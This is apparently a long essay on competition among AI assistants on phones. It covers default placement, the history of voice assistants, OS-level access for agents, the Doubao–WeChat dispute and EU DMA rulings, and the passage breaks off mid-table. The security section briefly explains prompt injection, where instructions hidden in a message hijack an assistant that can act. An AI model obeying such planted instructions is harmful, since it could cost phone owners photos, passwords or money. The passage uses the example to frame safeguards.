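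The Pew survey also suggests that defaults matter for people who haven't chosen any assistant. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, which is more than use chatbots at all. Among people who don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and only 5% thought they were highly likely to start within a year. They may still use an assistant that appears during something they already do.

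### What Android and iPhone owners use

The payments publisher PYMNTS surveyed 2,111 American adults in late March 2026. PYMNTS's *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone in Your Pocket* reports that 73% of Android users and 49% of iPhone users used Gemini, while 78% of Android users and 88% of iPhone users used ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* specifies that the Gemini percentages cover only people who use dedicated AI platforms, and attributes the gap in Gemini use between Android and iPhone users more to default placement than to preference.

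The default probably explains some of the 24-point gap, but a survey like this can't show how much. People who already like Gmail and Google Maps may be more likely to buy an Android phone and would also be more likely to use Gemini on an iPhone. The survey also has no baseline, so nobody knows how many of the same Android owners would have used Gemini if Google had offered it only as an app.

*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* has an older comparison that does give a starting point. Internet Explorer's share grew from 20% to 90% among customers of internet providers that agreed to make it the default, and from 20% to 30% at other providers. Because both groups started at 20%, a difference in customers' tastes is a less likely explanation. However, the providers that agreed may have been those whose customers were readiest to switch. The cleanest test for assistants would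 be to sell similar buyers the same phone with a randomly chosen default assistant, then check which assistant they used six months later.

The gap also depends on whether people who don't use AI are counted. In the PYMNTS survey, 49% of Android owners and 37% of iPhone owners didn't use it. If everyone else used a dedicated platform, Gemini would reach about 37% of all Android owners and about 31% of all iPhone owners, a gap of only six points. Google has put Gemini on far more phones than people use it on.

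Gemini has not replaced ChatGPT on phones where Gemini is the default. Most Android owners who use AI platforms also use ChatGPT, so the default seems mainly to add a second assistant. Half of the iPhone owners who use AI platforms use Gemini, even though it is not their phone's default.

Microsoft's experience with Copilot is a stronger warning to anyone planning to buy users through placement. PYMNTS cites data from Recon Analytics on workers whose employers provide AI tools. When Copilot was the only tool provided, 68% used it. When workers also had ChatGPT, only 18% chose Copilot, and when they had all three major platforms, 8% did. The drop is steep, though employers that provide only Copilot may differ in other ways from those that provide several tools.

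Many people stuck with Bing after two days, while office workers abandoned Copilot. The difference may be that inattention keeps people with a default only when they can use it without choosing it. Someone whose browser default has changed types into the same address bar as before, and the search goes to Bing without any further decision. Someone who wants help with a report has to open an assistant, and opening ChatGPT takes no more effort than opening Copilot.

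### Several assistants on one phone

Estimates of how many AI assistants people use vary widely. PYMNTS found that the average active AI user uses more than two platforms and that the heaviest users use nearly four. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* found that, of more than 1,000 Americans who use chatbots every week, 91% had used ChatGPT regularly at some point, 64% Gemini and 45% Siri. But Apptopia, which tracks app use, found that 86% of American users used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more, an average of about 1.2 apps each.

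Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of a user. Apptopia counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month, and it found more overlap when a single opening was enough. It also covered only apps, whereas the surveys include assistants used on a computer. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* also concludes, from a survey of 840 users, that most people start with one platform and do not add another.

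So people have often tried several assistants but rely on one. An owner who already has a favourite will rarely replace it with the device maker's default, but may also use the default for small jobs, because that doesn't require giving anything up.

People already divide their requests between assistants and search engines in this way, moving some questions to ChatGPT and still typing the rest into Google. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's at 95%, unchanged since September 2025.

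### Which requests follow the default

People are likely to use the default assistant for short requests that they make without opening an app, such as setting a timer, calling someone, getting directions or asking about what is on the screen. Each takes a few seconds, and most assistants can do them well enough that it isn't worth looking for a better one. People who have little interest in AI, and will use it only where they come across it, are also likely to use the default.

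People should choose the assistant they prefer over the one they are given when they can tell a good answer from a bad one and care about the difference, as in writing, studying or a long discussion of a health problem. The same applies to work, unless an employer allows only one tool. In these cases the user has to open an assistant and explain the problem, and will probably choose the one that already has the background.

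The figures by task support this division only weakly. PYMNTS found that 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini. The figures were 66% and 57% for planning travel, and 70% and 60% for learning. ChatGPT's lead is about the same in all three, and Gemini is well used even though these tasks call for some thought. The figures don't show whether the same is true of quick tasks such as setting timers and getting directions.

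It is harder to predict which assistant people will use for shopping and booking, the tasks that matter most to advertisers. A person comparing flights may open a favourite assistant, but one who says "book the cheaper one" while reading a message is more likely to use whichever assistant can read that message and operate the airline's app. If only the default can do both, even people who strongly prefer another assistant may use it to book.

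PYMNTS also found that 41% of AI users wanted to start exchanges with an assistant themselves, while 36% wanted it to make suggestions unprompted. Among the heaviest users, 55% preferred unprompted suggestions, against 18% of light users. Heavy users are the most likely to have a favourite assistant already, and an assistant needs access to what is happening on the phone to make unprompted suggestions. If their favourite lacks that access, they could accept a default they like less or buy a phone that provides it.

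## What earlier voice assistants did to hardware brands

Phones had default assistants for eleven years before ChatGPT launched. Apple launched Siri in October 2011, followed by Amazon's Alexa in 2014, Google Assistant in 2016 and Samsung's Bixby in 2017. Amazon and Google let other companies put their assistants on competing hardware, so this period was an earlier test of the claim that a shared assistant commoditises the device.

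### Apple and the BlackBerry comparison

In May 2016, the programmer Marco Arment worried in *If Google's right about AI, that's a problem for Apple* that Apple could decline as BlackBerry, once the leading smartphone maker, had (Arment, 2016). He pointed out that BlackBerry's phones were still the best for email and calls when the iPhone changed what people wanted a phone for. BlackBerry had no comparable operating system or app store, and nothing it did in 2007 could have closed the gap in time. If assistants became the next reason to want a phone, Apple would have the same problem, because Google had spent years building the data services and hiring the people that a good assistant needs.

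Arment thought this was a big "if". He changed the post's title, originally "Avoiding BlackBerry's fate", so that readers wouldn't take it as a prediction. He expected Apple to be fine if people kept tapping on a grid of apps.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, replied that BlackBerry fell because people stopped buying its phones (Gruber, 2016). Even if Apple never matched Google's assistant, he didn't see why a good assistant from Google would make anyone less keen on Apple's devices. He recalled the iPhone's launch in 2007, when Google's chief executive joked that the two companies had merged without merging, each doing what it did best. Apple has since returned to a similar arrangement by using Google's Gemini technology in Siri.

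The economist Joshua Gans argued in *Asking the right questions on Apple* that the danger depended partly on whether one company would control the dominant kind of assistant or leave it open. If Google had kept its assistant exclusive to Android, Android phones would have had an advantage over the iPhone. But Google released it as an iPhone app in 2017, so iPhone owners who preferred it could use it without changing phones.

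Ten years later, Arment and Gruber both look right. Apple fell behind in AI and had to turn to Google, as Arment feared. Apple also took more than half of phone makers' wholesale revenue in early 2026, which supports Gruber.

### Amazon's Alexa

Alexa reached other companies' products in two ways. A speaker maker could build Alexa in, so that its speaker listened and answered much as Amazon's own Echo did. A maker of lamps, locks or thermostats could let an Alexa speaker control them. By September 2019, shoppers could choose from 85,000 products that worked with Alexa, according to the US House Judiciary Committee's investigation of digital markets. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon and its partners had sold around 500 million Alexa devices.

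Amazon sold its own speakers cheaply, hoping owners would use them to shop, and the committee concluded that Amazon priced its smart-home devices below cost. An Echo Dot cost about $50, while Apple charged $349 for its HomePod in 2018. In January 2019 Amazon had 61.1% of the American smart speaker market, Google had 23.8% and Apple had 2.7%. Apple cut the HomePod's price that year and dropped the model in 2021.

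Smart speakers therefore look commoditised, and a Google employee called them "a very-hard-to-differentiate product" in a 2018 email that the committee obtained. But sharing Alexa with other makers probably wasn't what made the speakers cheap, since Amazon could have undercut those makers just as easily if it had kept Alexa to itself. Their problem was that the assistant's owner also sold hardware and didn't need to make money on it. The earlier arithmetic of complements doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes that the phone makers and the assistant's owner are separate companies. Google also makes phones, but it charges ordinary prices for its Pixels.

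Amazon didn't gain the profit that speaker makers lost. Its devices division was losing more than $5 billion a year, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2022). A later Journal investigation, summarised by GeekWire, put the losses at more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. These losses include Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells (Thurrott, *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business*), and Alexa's share isn't public. Amazon kept investing partly because its internal measures gave an optimistic estimate of how much Alexa added to its other sales.

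Amazon was well placed to profit from voice shopping. In product categories where it had its own brands, Alexa recommended them 17% of the time, although they made up only about 2% of sales, according to a Bain & Company study that the committee cites. But very few people bought anything by voice. Without that income, cheap speakers brought Amazon more users but no profit, and the buyers benefited from the low prices.

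Amazon did get data from other makers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon had told Vivint, which makes smart-home devices, that it could stay on the Echo only if it handed over data from every Vivint device in Echo customers' homes. Google's staff noted that companies also had a reason to support Alexa because Amazon would stop selling their products in its online store if they didn't. An AI company without a store couldn't make that threat, so it would probably find it harder than Amazon did to get its assistant onto other companies' hardware.

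### Bixby and Google Assistant on one phone

The Galaxy S8 of 2017 came with both Bixby and Google Assistant. Samsung gave Bixby its own side button and stopped owners from assigning the button to anything else, as BGR complained at the time. Samsung wanted Bixby to operate the phone's apps by voice, much as AI agents now do. But it often misunderstood people and couldn't do much, according to Digital Trends' *Operation Shush*, and many owners opened it only when they pressed the button by accident.

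Few people used Samsung's Bixby. *Apple Siri Continues to Lead in Voice Assistant Usage on Smartphones* (2018) reported a September 2018 survey of 1,040 American adults. Among those who used a voice assistant on their phone, 44% used Siri, 30% Google Assistant, 17% Alexa and 4% Bixby. If about a quarter of these assistant users owned a Galaxy, only around 16% of those owners used Bixby, though some of their phones would have been too old to have it. In a Microsoft survey described in PhoneArena's *Study claims Siri and Google Assistant are equal*, Bixby was at most part of an "other" category that totalled 1%.

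Samsung gradually stopped promoting Bixby, its voice assistant. The Galaxy S10 of 2019 was the last phone with a Bixby button, and the Galaxy Home, a speaker built around Bixby, never went on sale. By the Galaxy S21 in 2021, a swipe from the corner of the screen opened Google Assistant, and Digital Trends' reviewer set up the phone without seeing any mention of Bixby.

Google agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years to make its search engine, voice assistant and Play Store the defaults on Samsung's devices, according to court testimony reported in The Star's *For Google Play, dominating the Android world was ‘existential’* (2023). Samsung was selling roughly 250 million phones a year at the time, so Google was paying about $8 a phone. Most of the money was probably for search, which earned Google far more than its assistant did.

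Bixby seems to have helped Samsung bargain with Google even though it was unpopular. Reuters (2020) reported in July that Samsung was considering dropping Bixby and its own app store as part of a new deal with Google, and that Google was offering better terms than before if it did. Samsung kept both. According to The Keyword, Google now also pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum and a share of advertising revenue for carrying Gemini.

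Although the shared assistant beat Samsung's own, Bixby, Samsung sold about one in five of the world's smartphones in both 2017 and 2022. The pricing model predicts this for a company whose assistant had never given it a lead. Samsung lost whatever it had spent developing Bixby, but people had not been buying Galaxy phones for the assistant.

### Two assistants on a Sonos speaker

Sonos, an American maker of multi-room speakers, had no general assistant of its own. It added Alexa in 2017 and Google Assistant in 2019, and told Congress that it considered both essential. Sonos' *Responses for the Record* (2020) set out its complaints about Amazon and Google.

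Sonos had developed a way to run Alexa and Google Assistant on one speaker, so that an owner could use either for any request. Amazon and Google both resisted at first. By March 2020 Amazon had dropped its objection, but Google still refused, so owners had to pick one assistant and go through several steps to change it. Google gave technical reasons, while Sonos said it already had the technology, according to 9to5Google. A federal lawsuit accuses Google of using such restrictions on many kinds of device to keep people away from rival search engines, according to Competition Policy International.

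Sonos also had to show both companies its unreleased products, in Google's case more than a year ahead, and the companies told it only part of what they learned about how its customers used the assistants. Sonos couldn't match their prices because it had no other business to cover the losses. It was suing Google over patents at the time, so its account isn't neutral, but other makers told European investigators much the same. The European Commission's *Final report* (2022) on connected devices, which drew on answers from more than 200 companies, describes makers' fears that the assistants' owners would come between them and their customers and that people would stop recognising their brands.

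That didn't happen to Sonos, at least in these years. Its revenue grew from just under $1 billion in its 2017 financial year to about $1.7 billion in 2021, helped by the pandemic, and its gross margin stayed above 40%. It had only 2.2% of the American smart speaker market in January 2019, but its customers were paying for good sound and speakers that worked together, which a $50 Echo Dot didn't offer. Sonos resembles the maker in the pricing model that has a weak assistant and gains when a better one becomes available to all makers. In return for access to better assistants, Sonos gave up information and some control over its product.

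### Timers, music and the weather

Several studies cited by Sonos found that people mostly used smart speakers to play music, set alarms and check the weather. The Journal found much the same for the Echo. Slashdot's *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* (2024) carries an extract in which a former senior employee recalled the worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people only to make "a smart timer". Any of the assistants could set a timer, so it hardly mattered which one a device had. BGR cites a 2017 survey by the marketing company Fluent as evidence that people didn't care which assistant was on their phone.

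Earlier voice assistants usually failed at harder requests. The original Alexa answered simple questions and commands from a set of prepared responses, according to Fortune. By January 2020, outside developers had written more than 70,000 add-ons, called skills, for its American users. But to shop at a store other than Amazon, an owner had to switch on that store's skill and enter billing details again. Bixby's users had to think about how to phrase a request, and anyone who has to do that twice will probably use the touchscreen instead.

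The European Commission found that smartphone apps remained the most popular way to control connected devices, even when an assistant could do it. Someone who adjusted the heating in the thermostat maker's app still saw that maker's name and menus. Device makers had feared for their brands because they expected people to stop opening these apps, but people mostly kept using them.

Under the pricing model, phone makers had little at stake in these assistants. The leading phone maker in the earlier example has a lead worth $300. If its assistant accounts for only $10 of that and every phone gets an equally good one, the leader's price falls by about $3 and its profit by less than 3%. Such a small change would be hard to notice among the effects of new cameras, bigger screens and exchange rates.

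### What has changed by 2026

| Limit on the old assistants | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| They understood only simple requests | Gone |
| People used them for a few small jobs | Gone for the half of American adults who use chatbots |
| Their owners earned little from each user | Partly gone, since some users pay for subscriptions |
| They could rarely finish a task in an app | Going, where the phone's software and the app allow it |
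| Few people chose a device for its assistant | Still true of phones |
| People wanted a screen for most things | Still true |

The first two changes make Bixby's history weak evidence about phones today. If the leader's assistant accounts for $150 of its lead instead of $10, sharing the assistant costs the leader 36% of its profit, as in the original example. Arment's condition is also more plausible than in 2016, because people now use assistants for work and study.

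Smart speakers may be a better guide than old phones to a world where people do most things through an assistant, because the assistant was much of what a speaker offered. Apple took only 2.7% of that market despite its brand and design. But the HomePod also came out late and cost about seven times as much as an Echo Dot, so its assistant may not be why it sold poorly. And Sonos did well with an even smaller share.

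There is still little sign that people choose phones for their assistants. In *One UI 9 could have caught up to Google*, Radochia (2026), a Galaxy owner who likes Samsung's software, writes that its AI features aren't yet a reason to pick a Galaxy over another phone. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it is consistent with the surveys of phone buyers.

Assistants have made more progress on completing tasks. Galaxy owners can already have Gemini run tasks in the background, and Samsung may soon give Bixby the same ability (Rao, 2026, *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby*). SamMobile obtained an early version that can reportedly book hotels and schedule appointments, but the site tested it only by asking for the dollar's exchange rate against the rupee every morning.

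Restrictions like the one Sonos faced still exist. A test version of Samsung's software lets owners schedule a request to Gemini or Perplexity, such as a morning news briefing. Perplexity answers aloud automatically. With Gemini, the request appears on the screen, but the owner has to tap to send it because Google's app blocks Samsung's software from sending it (Siddiqui, 2026, *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*).

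## Access to apps and personal data on the phone

Any leading AI model can understand the request "Move tonight's dinner to eight and tell Priya." To carry it out, an assistant also has to hear the request, find the booking, change the time in the restaurant's app, deal with any deposit and message Priya. Most of these steps need system-level access, and the company that controls the phone's operating system decides which assistants get it.

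### Moving a dinner booking

The table compares each system's own assistant with an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that the owner has installed.

| Step | Siri on an iPhone | Installed app on an iPhone | Gemini on Android | Installed app on Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the request | Wake word or side button | Owner opens the app or sets up a shortcut | Wake word or a button | Owner opens the app, or makes it the default so that a button opens it |
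| Find the booking | Searches messages, email and calendar | Calendar, with permission, but not Apple's Messages | Google's apps, and data other apps store on the phone | Calendar, with permission, but not other apps' stored data |
| Read the screen | Yes | Only if the owner shares it | Yes | If it is the default and the owner calls it up, or if the owner shares the screen |
| Change the booking and tell Priya | Uses actions that the apps offer | Opens the app and drafts a message for the owner to send | Uses actions that the apps offer, or operates the screen | Opens the app and drafts a message for the owner to send |
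| Pay a deposit | Takes the owner to the payment, which the owner approves | Owner finds the payment and approves it | Takes the owner to the payment, which the owner approves | Owner finds the payment and approves it |

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes many of these Android functions as available almost exclusively to Gemini. A third-party assistant can still work out each step, but the owner has to copy information between apps and press the buttons. Changing a booking by hand takes about a minute, so an assistant that saves only part of that work is hardly worth opening.

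The built-in assistants can't always do everything the table lists as allowed, either. In July, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that a test version of iOS 27 let Siri read data from outside apps, but the only examples anyone had found were the battery levels of electric cars. Siri can move the dinner only if the developer of the restaurant's app has written that action for it.

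Some of the task doesn't need the phone. If the dinner is in Google Calendar and the booking service has an online connection to ChatGPT, ChatGPT can change the calendar entry and the booking from a data centre, with permission from the user and both services. Apple's Messages offers no such connection. Control of the operating system therefore matters most for things that exist only on the phone, such as text messages, whatever is on the screen and apps with no online connection.

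### What the phone knows about its owner

Evans argued in 2024 that this kind of information gave Apple a strong position in AI. He distinguished a "context model", which works with the owner's emails, messages, photos and locations, from a "world model", which answers general questions such as what to cook. ChatGPT, Apple's plug-in for general questions, received none of the owner's context. Several companies already had a good world model, and Evans thought Apple could build one too if it spent enough. A context model is harder to copy because it needs a platform that about a billion people already use. Apple's software also routed each question, so Apple could gradually send fewer to ChatGPT.

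Access to the personal context on a phone hasn't been enough on its own. In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features that were meant to use it, and it later built them with Google's help. Meanwhile, third-party assistants have gathered context from years of conversations and from the email and calendar accounts that users connect. ChatGPT may have more information than the phone about its owner's worries at work, but it won't have the text that just arrived from a friend who is running late.

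Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod at Apple, thinks OpenAI is developing its own device to get context that Apple won't let it take from the phone. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that OpenAI has to "recreate the GPS, the microphones, the speakers, the cameras". Fadell expects the device to be something like a smartphone without a screen, which would send what it senses to OpenAI's agents through the owner's phone.

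Fadell overstates Apple's restrictions. An iPhone app can use the microphone, camera and location if the owner agrees, although iOS limits what it can do in the background and stops it from watching other apps. A pendant with its own sensors could listen all day, but it couldn't read a text message or change a booking in an app. OpenAI would learn more about the owner's surroundings but would still need Apple's permission to read or change much of what is on the phone.

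### Declared actions and screen operation

Apple's *App Intents*, introduced in 2022, lets developers declare what their apps can do. For example, the developer of a restaurant app can define an action for changing a reservation and specify that it needs the booking and the new time. When the phone's owner asks to change a reservation, Siri chooses that action, fills in the details and passes them to the app, which makes the change with its own code and reports the result. Android's equivalent is *App Functions*.

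An agent can also look at the screen and tap and type as a person would. Android supports this through Computer Control, which opens the app in a separate virtual window so the owner can keep using the phone.

| | Declared actions | Screen operation |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Can refuse by not writing the action | Has nothing to write, but can block activity it believes is automated |
| Operating system's owner | Can refuse to let an assistant use the actions | Can refuse to let an assistant see or operate other apps |
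| Phone's owner | Can refuse permission | Can refuse permission |

Declared actions should be more reliable than tapping, because an agent that taps can press the wrong button or get lost when the developer redesigns a page. In the best available test, *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent 30 tasks in real apps on ordinary Android, where it worked through the screen, and on a version they had redesigned for agents. The redesign added direct commands, simplified descriptions of the screen and the ability to work in the background, so the test can't show how much the direct commands alone helped. The agent's average completion score, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 54% to 76%. On the tasks it finished in both versions, it used about half as much text and took 44% less time with the redesign. The researchers chose tasks that suited their design, so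 the gain would probably be smaller in everyday use.

The results suggest that the operating system matters a great deal even when the AI model stays the same. A phone maker's assistant could still finish more tasks than its rivals even if its model is slightly weaker.

Some app developers have more reason than others to support AI agents. A restaurant gets a customer whether a person or an agent makes the booking, but a shopping app that sells advertising and sponsored listings earns less if an agent ignores them and buys the cheapest product. The owners of the apps where screen operation is most useful are also the most likely to object to it.

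### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant based on Doubao, its popular chatbot. The assistant came on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that sold for 3,499 yuan, or about $500. ZTE had given the assistant system-level access, so it could read the screen and operate other companies' apps. It could compare a product's price in several shopping apps and prepare the order, leaving the owner to pay. It could also book travel and answer messages.

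Within days, some owners reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app that most people in China use, had interrupted their logins. On 3 December ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special measures and that the assistant might have triggered existing security protections. Owners also reported restrictions in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and several banking apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced that it would limit the assistant in financial apps, in some games and in apps that reward people for using them. It said the assistant acted only with the owner's permission and called for clearer rules instead of blanket refusals.

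Tencent's position seemed to harden in January 2026, when its chief executive, Pony Ma, reportedly told staff that assistants which send recordings of people's screens to the cloud were unsafe and irresponsible. The companies hadn't settled the matter by then, and no court or regulator had ruled on it.

The security concerns were real, since a banking app can't easily distinguish a helpful agent from a thief's software. But the dispute was also commercial. Tencent has its own AI assistant, and WeChat earns money from advertising, payments and the small programs that run inside it. If people reached these through Doubao, WeChat could become an interchangeable service behind ByteDance's assistant.

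ZTE's permission was of little use without Tencent's. A phone is nearly impossible to sell in China if WeChat doesn't work properly on it, so Tencent has more power over a small phone maker than the phone maker has over Tencent. This qualifies Evans's argument about context. Even if the phone holds the owner's messages, the company whose app contains them still decides what an assistant may do with them.

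### Who should be able to refuse

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether software can act inside a person's account when that person wants it to. They define a *delegation right* as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The holder can withdraw this authority at any time. The proxy acts in the holder's name and can't do anything the holder couldn't do by hand. The right wouldn't let an AI company collect data for itself or defeat a security check.

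Their model compares three arrangements. To use invented figures, suppose an AI company could spend $10 million making its agent work well in a shopping app, and that this would create $16 million of value. Under *platform control*, the app's owner can wait until the money is spent, then demand half of the $16 million by threatening to block the agent. The AI company would be left with $8 million, less than the $10 million cost, so it doesn't invest.

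Under *user control*, the app can't block an agent the user has authorised. The AI company invests, but it may skip a $3 million safety measure that would prevent $5 million of harm, because most of the harm would fall on the app and its other users. Under *certified delegation*, the app must admit any agent that meets a published standard for security, record-keeping and user consent, and may refuse any other. The AI company then has a reason to invest and to pay for the safety measure.

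Certified delegation does better than platform control or user control in Zhang and Xu's simulations, which they present as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. They think the best arrangement depends on the app, with a stronger case for platform control where privacy between users matters most and for user control where the agent adds most of the value. By this reasoning, Tencent has a better case for controlling access to WeChat, which contains other people's messages, than Alibaba has for controlling access to Taobao.

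Zhang and Xu write about apps and online accounts, but the owner of an operating system can also block an agent after someone else has paid to develop it. That block has wider effects, because it can keep the agent out of every app on the phone at once.

### The Digital Markets Act on Android

The European Union has now chosen something close to certified delegation for Android. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) places permanent obligations on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the same operating-system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on how this requirement applies to AI assistants on Android.

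Google must open 11 features to rival assistants, including the wake word, the home button, the contents of the screen, data that apps store on the phone, App Functions and Computer Control. It must also let them work with Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several of its other apps. An assistant doesn't have to be the phone's default to get this access, and when Google adds to one of the features for Gemini, it must give rivals the addition at the same time. The phone's owner has to agree to the access. Other companies still choose which of their apps' declared actions and stored data to share.

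Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let one phone respond to several assistants' wake words. If Google complies, ChatGPT should be able to move the dinner booking on a Galaxy in Paris about as easily as Gemini can.

Google may require assistants to pass a certification before they use the five most sensitive features, which include declared actions, screen operation and stored app data. It has to publish its final terms by 1 May 2027, and each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these are the features a rival most needs and that Google will have too much say over its own competitors. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies and appoints whoever hears the appeals. Some criteria are vague, such as the requirement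 that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission said in an earlier decision on Apple that a gatekeeper can't use its discretion to decide who benefits from access.

This is a serious weakness because certification solves the problem in Zhang and Xu's model by removing the platform's power to refuse arbitrarily, and Google could keep some of that power by reading vague terms strictly. But an assistant that can operate a banking app is more dangerous than the headphones and watches covered by the Apple decision, so the Commission had some reason to be more cautious.

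Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that the company cited privacy concerns. The deadlines still apply during an appeal unless the court suspends them.

### Why European iPhones lack Siri AI

The same article of the DMA applies to the iPhone. The Commission's first decision on how Apple must comply covered connected devices from other companies, as Pinsent Masons explains, and did not address assistants. The issue of assistants became urgent in June 2026, when Apple presented the new Siri.

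Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that Siri AI wouldn't be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU when iOS 27 came out that autumn. Apple said the Commission would force it to give any assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same features safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

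The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account. He said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from launching new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He also said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards (Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June that Stanciuc (2026) described as "constructive" in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, but the call didn't end the dispute.

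An 18-month head start would have helped Apple even if all its security concerns were sincere. Users would have built up a history with Siri, and some would have stopped looking for alternatives before those worked properly.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. The DMA's rules on operating systems cover Apple's iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, so Apple doesn't have to give other assistants the access Siri has on a Mac. Mac owners have also long been able to let outside programs read the screen and control other apps. Apple evidently accepts that risk on computers, though phones hold more private information and far more people own them.

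Since December 2025, iPhone owners in Japan have been able to assign the side button to another company's voice assistant, following a Japanese law on competition in smartphone software. This makes it easier to start a conversation with an assistant such as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still can't operate a restaurant's app.

### Security against competition

Instructions hidden in a message are a much greater risk when an assistant can act as well as read. A stranger could send such a message, and the assistant might obey it as if the instructions came from the phone's owner. An assistant that can only summarise messages might then give the owner a bad summary, but with one that can also open files and make purchases, the owner could lose photos, passwords or money. Apple points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems this way. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants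 could soon gain full access to Android features*, Google warns that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses safeguards in the phone and could be catastrophic for security.

Siri and Gemini face the same attacks, so the danger is a reason to restrict every assistant, not just those from other companies. Apple and Google can reply that they know their own assistants better than they could know dozens of others, and that customers will blame them when something goes wrong. Consent is also a weak protection, because many people agree to any permission request, and Priya never agreed to let an assistant read her messages.

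A phone could enforce the same protections for all assistants. In Zhao and colleagues' version of Android, the system replaces a home address or card number with a placeholder before the assistant sees it. When the assistant needs to enter the number in a form, a trusted part of the system checks that the use is allowed, asks the owner if necessary and fills in the real number. Apple's proposed intermediary might work similarly, although its announcement gave few technical details.

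The argument for opening access is that a company that controls the operating system can otherwise win with a worse assistant. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), and the restrictions make rival assistants less attractive to them. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that only regulation can secure equal access, and that it has to come in advance because ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. A remedy after ten years would be too late because users' histories accumulate every month.

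ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without system-level access, which is evidence that third-party assistants can compete without it. But people adopted it mostly for writing and answering questions, which require very little access to the phone, so its success is weaker evidence about which assistants they will use for bookings, purchases and messages.

A restriction is easier to accept as a security measure if the company's own assistant has to obey it too and a careful rival can satisfy it. Apple's intermediary might have passed this test if it had been ready at the same time as Siri AI. Apple also sent the Commission a long response to the draft measures for Android, alleging several legal errors, including that the Commission wanted access to extend to uses that the gatekeeper doesn't pursue with its own services. A precedent set for Android could later apply to the iPhone.

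### Google's control of most Android phones

Apple can use access as a bargaining tool because it makes both the iPhone and iOS. On most Android phones outside China, Google has this tool because it controls App Functions and Computer Control, and its licensing terms limit what a phone maker can do differently. The Commission therefore addressed its decision to Google. The decision covers Android phones from other makers, and Google can't pass the work of complying on to them.

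A phone maker such as Samsung can put its own assistant on its phones and give deeper access to an app it preinstalls, as ZTE did for Doubao. But Samsung can't offer an AI company exclusive access to Android's main functions, because Google decides who may use them.

Under the EU decision, makers can still sell the default position, though it will probably be worth less. If every assistant gets the same access, the payment in the earlier auction example falls from $7.50 per user back towards $3. But the Galaxy becomes a better product, because its owner can choose any assistant and have it work properly.

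Under the pricing model, Apple, too, may lose some profit because of its restrictions. Suppose maker A leads B by $150 before counting assistants. A's own assistant is worth $150 to each buyer, and an outside one with full access is worth $200. If B gives the outside assistant full access and A doesn't, A's lead shrinks to $100 and its profit is $112 per buyer in the market. If A also gives it full access, A's lead returns to $150 and its profit rises to $133.

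So blocking a better assistant doesn't help A sell phones, and makes sense only if it protects at least as much income elsewhere as it loses on phones. That income could come from app-store commissions, payments for defaults or the loyalty of people whose history is stored with A's own assistant. Apple earns roughly $27 a year per iPhone from the App Store and Google's search payments, and owners keep their phones for several years, so it could rationally accept quite a large loss on the phones. The balance could change in Europe from August 2027, when ChatGPT or Claude may be able to do things on a Galaxy that Apple doesn't let them do on an iPhone.

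## How device makers and assistant companies have responded

A device maker that controls access to its phone still needs an assistant people want to use. Apple keeps the Siri name but pays Google for help with the underlying model. Samsung puts several companies' assistants on one phone, while Google and some Chinese makers build their own models. OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant but no phone, is developing hardware.

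| Strategy | Who pays whom | Name the user sees | Who holds the data | How easily the supplier can be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License a model (Apple) | Apple pays Google | Siri | Apple's system, closed to Google | Users might not notice, but Apple needs another model as good |
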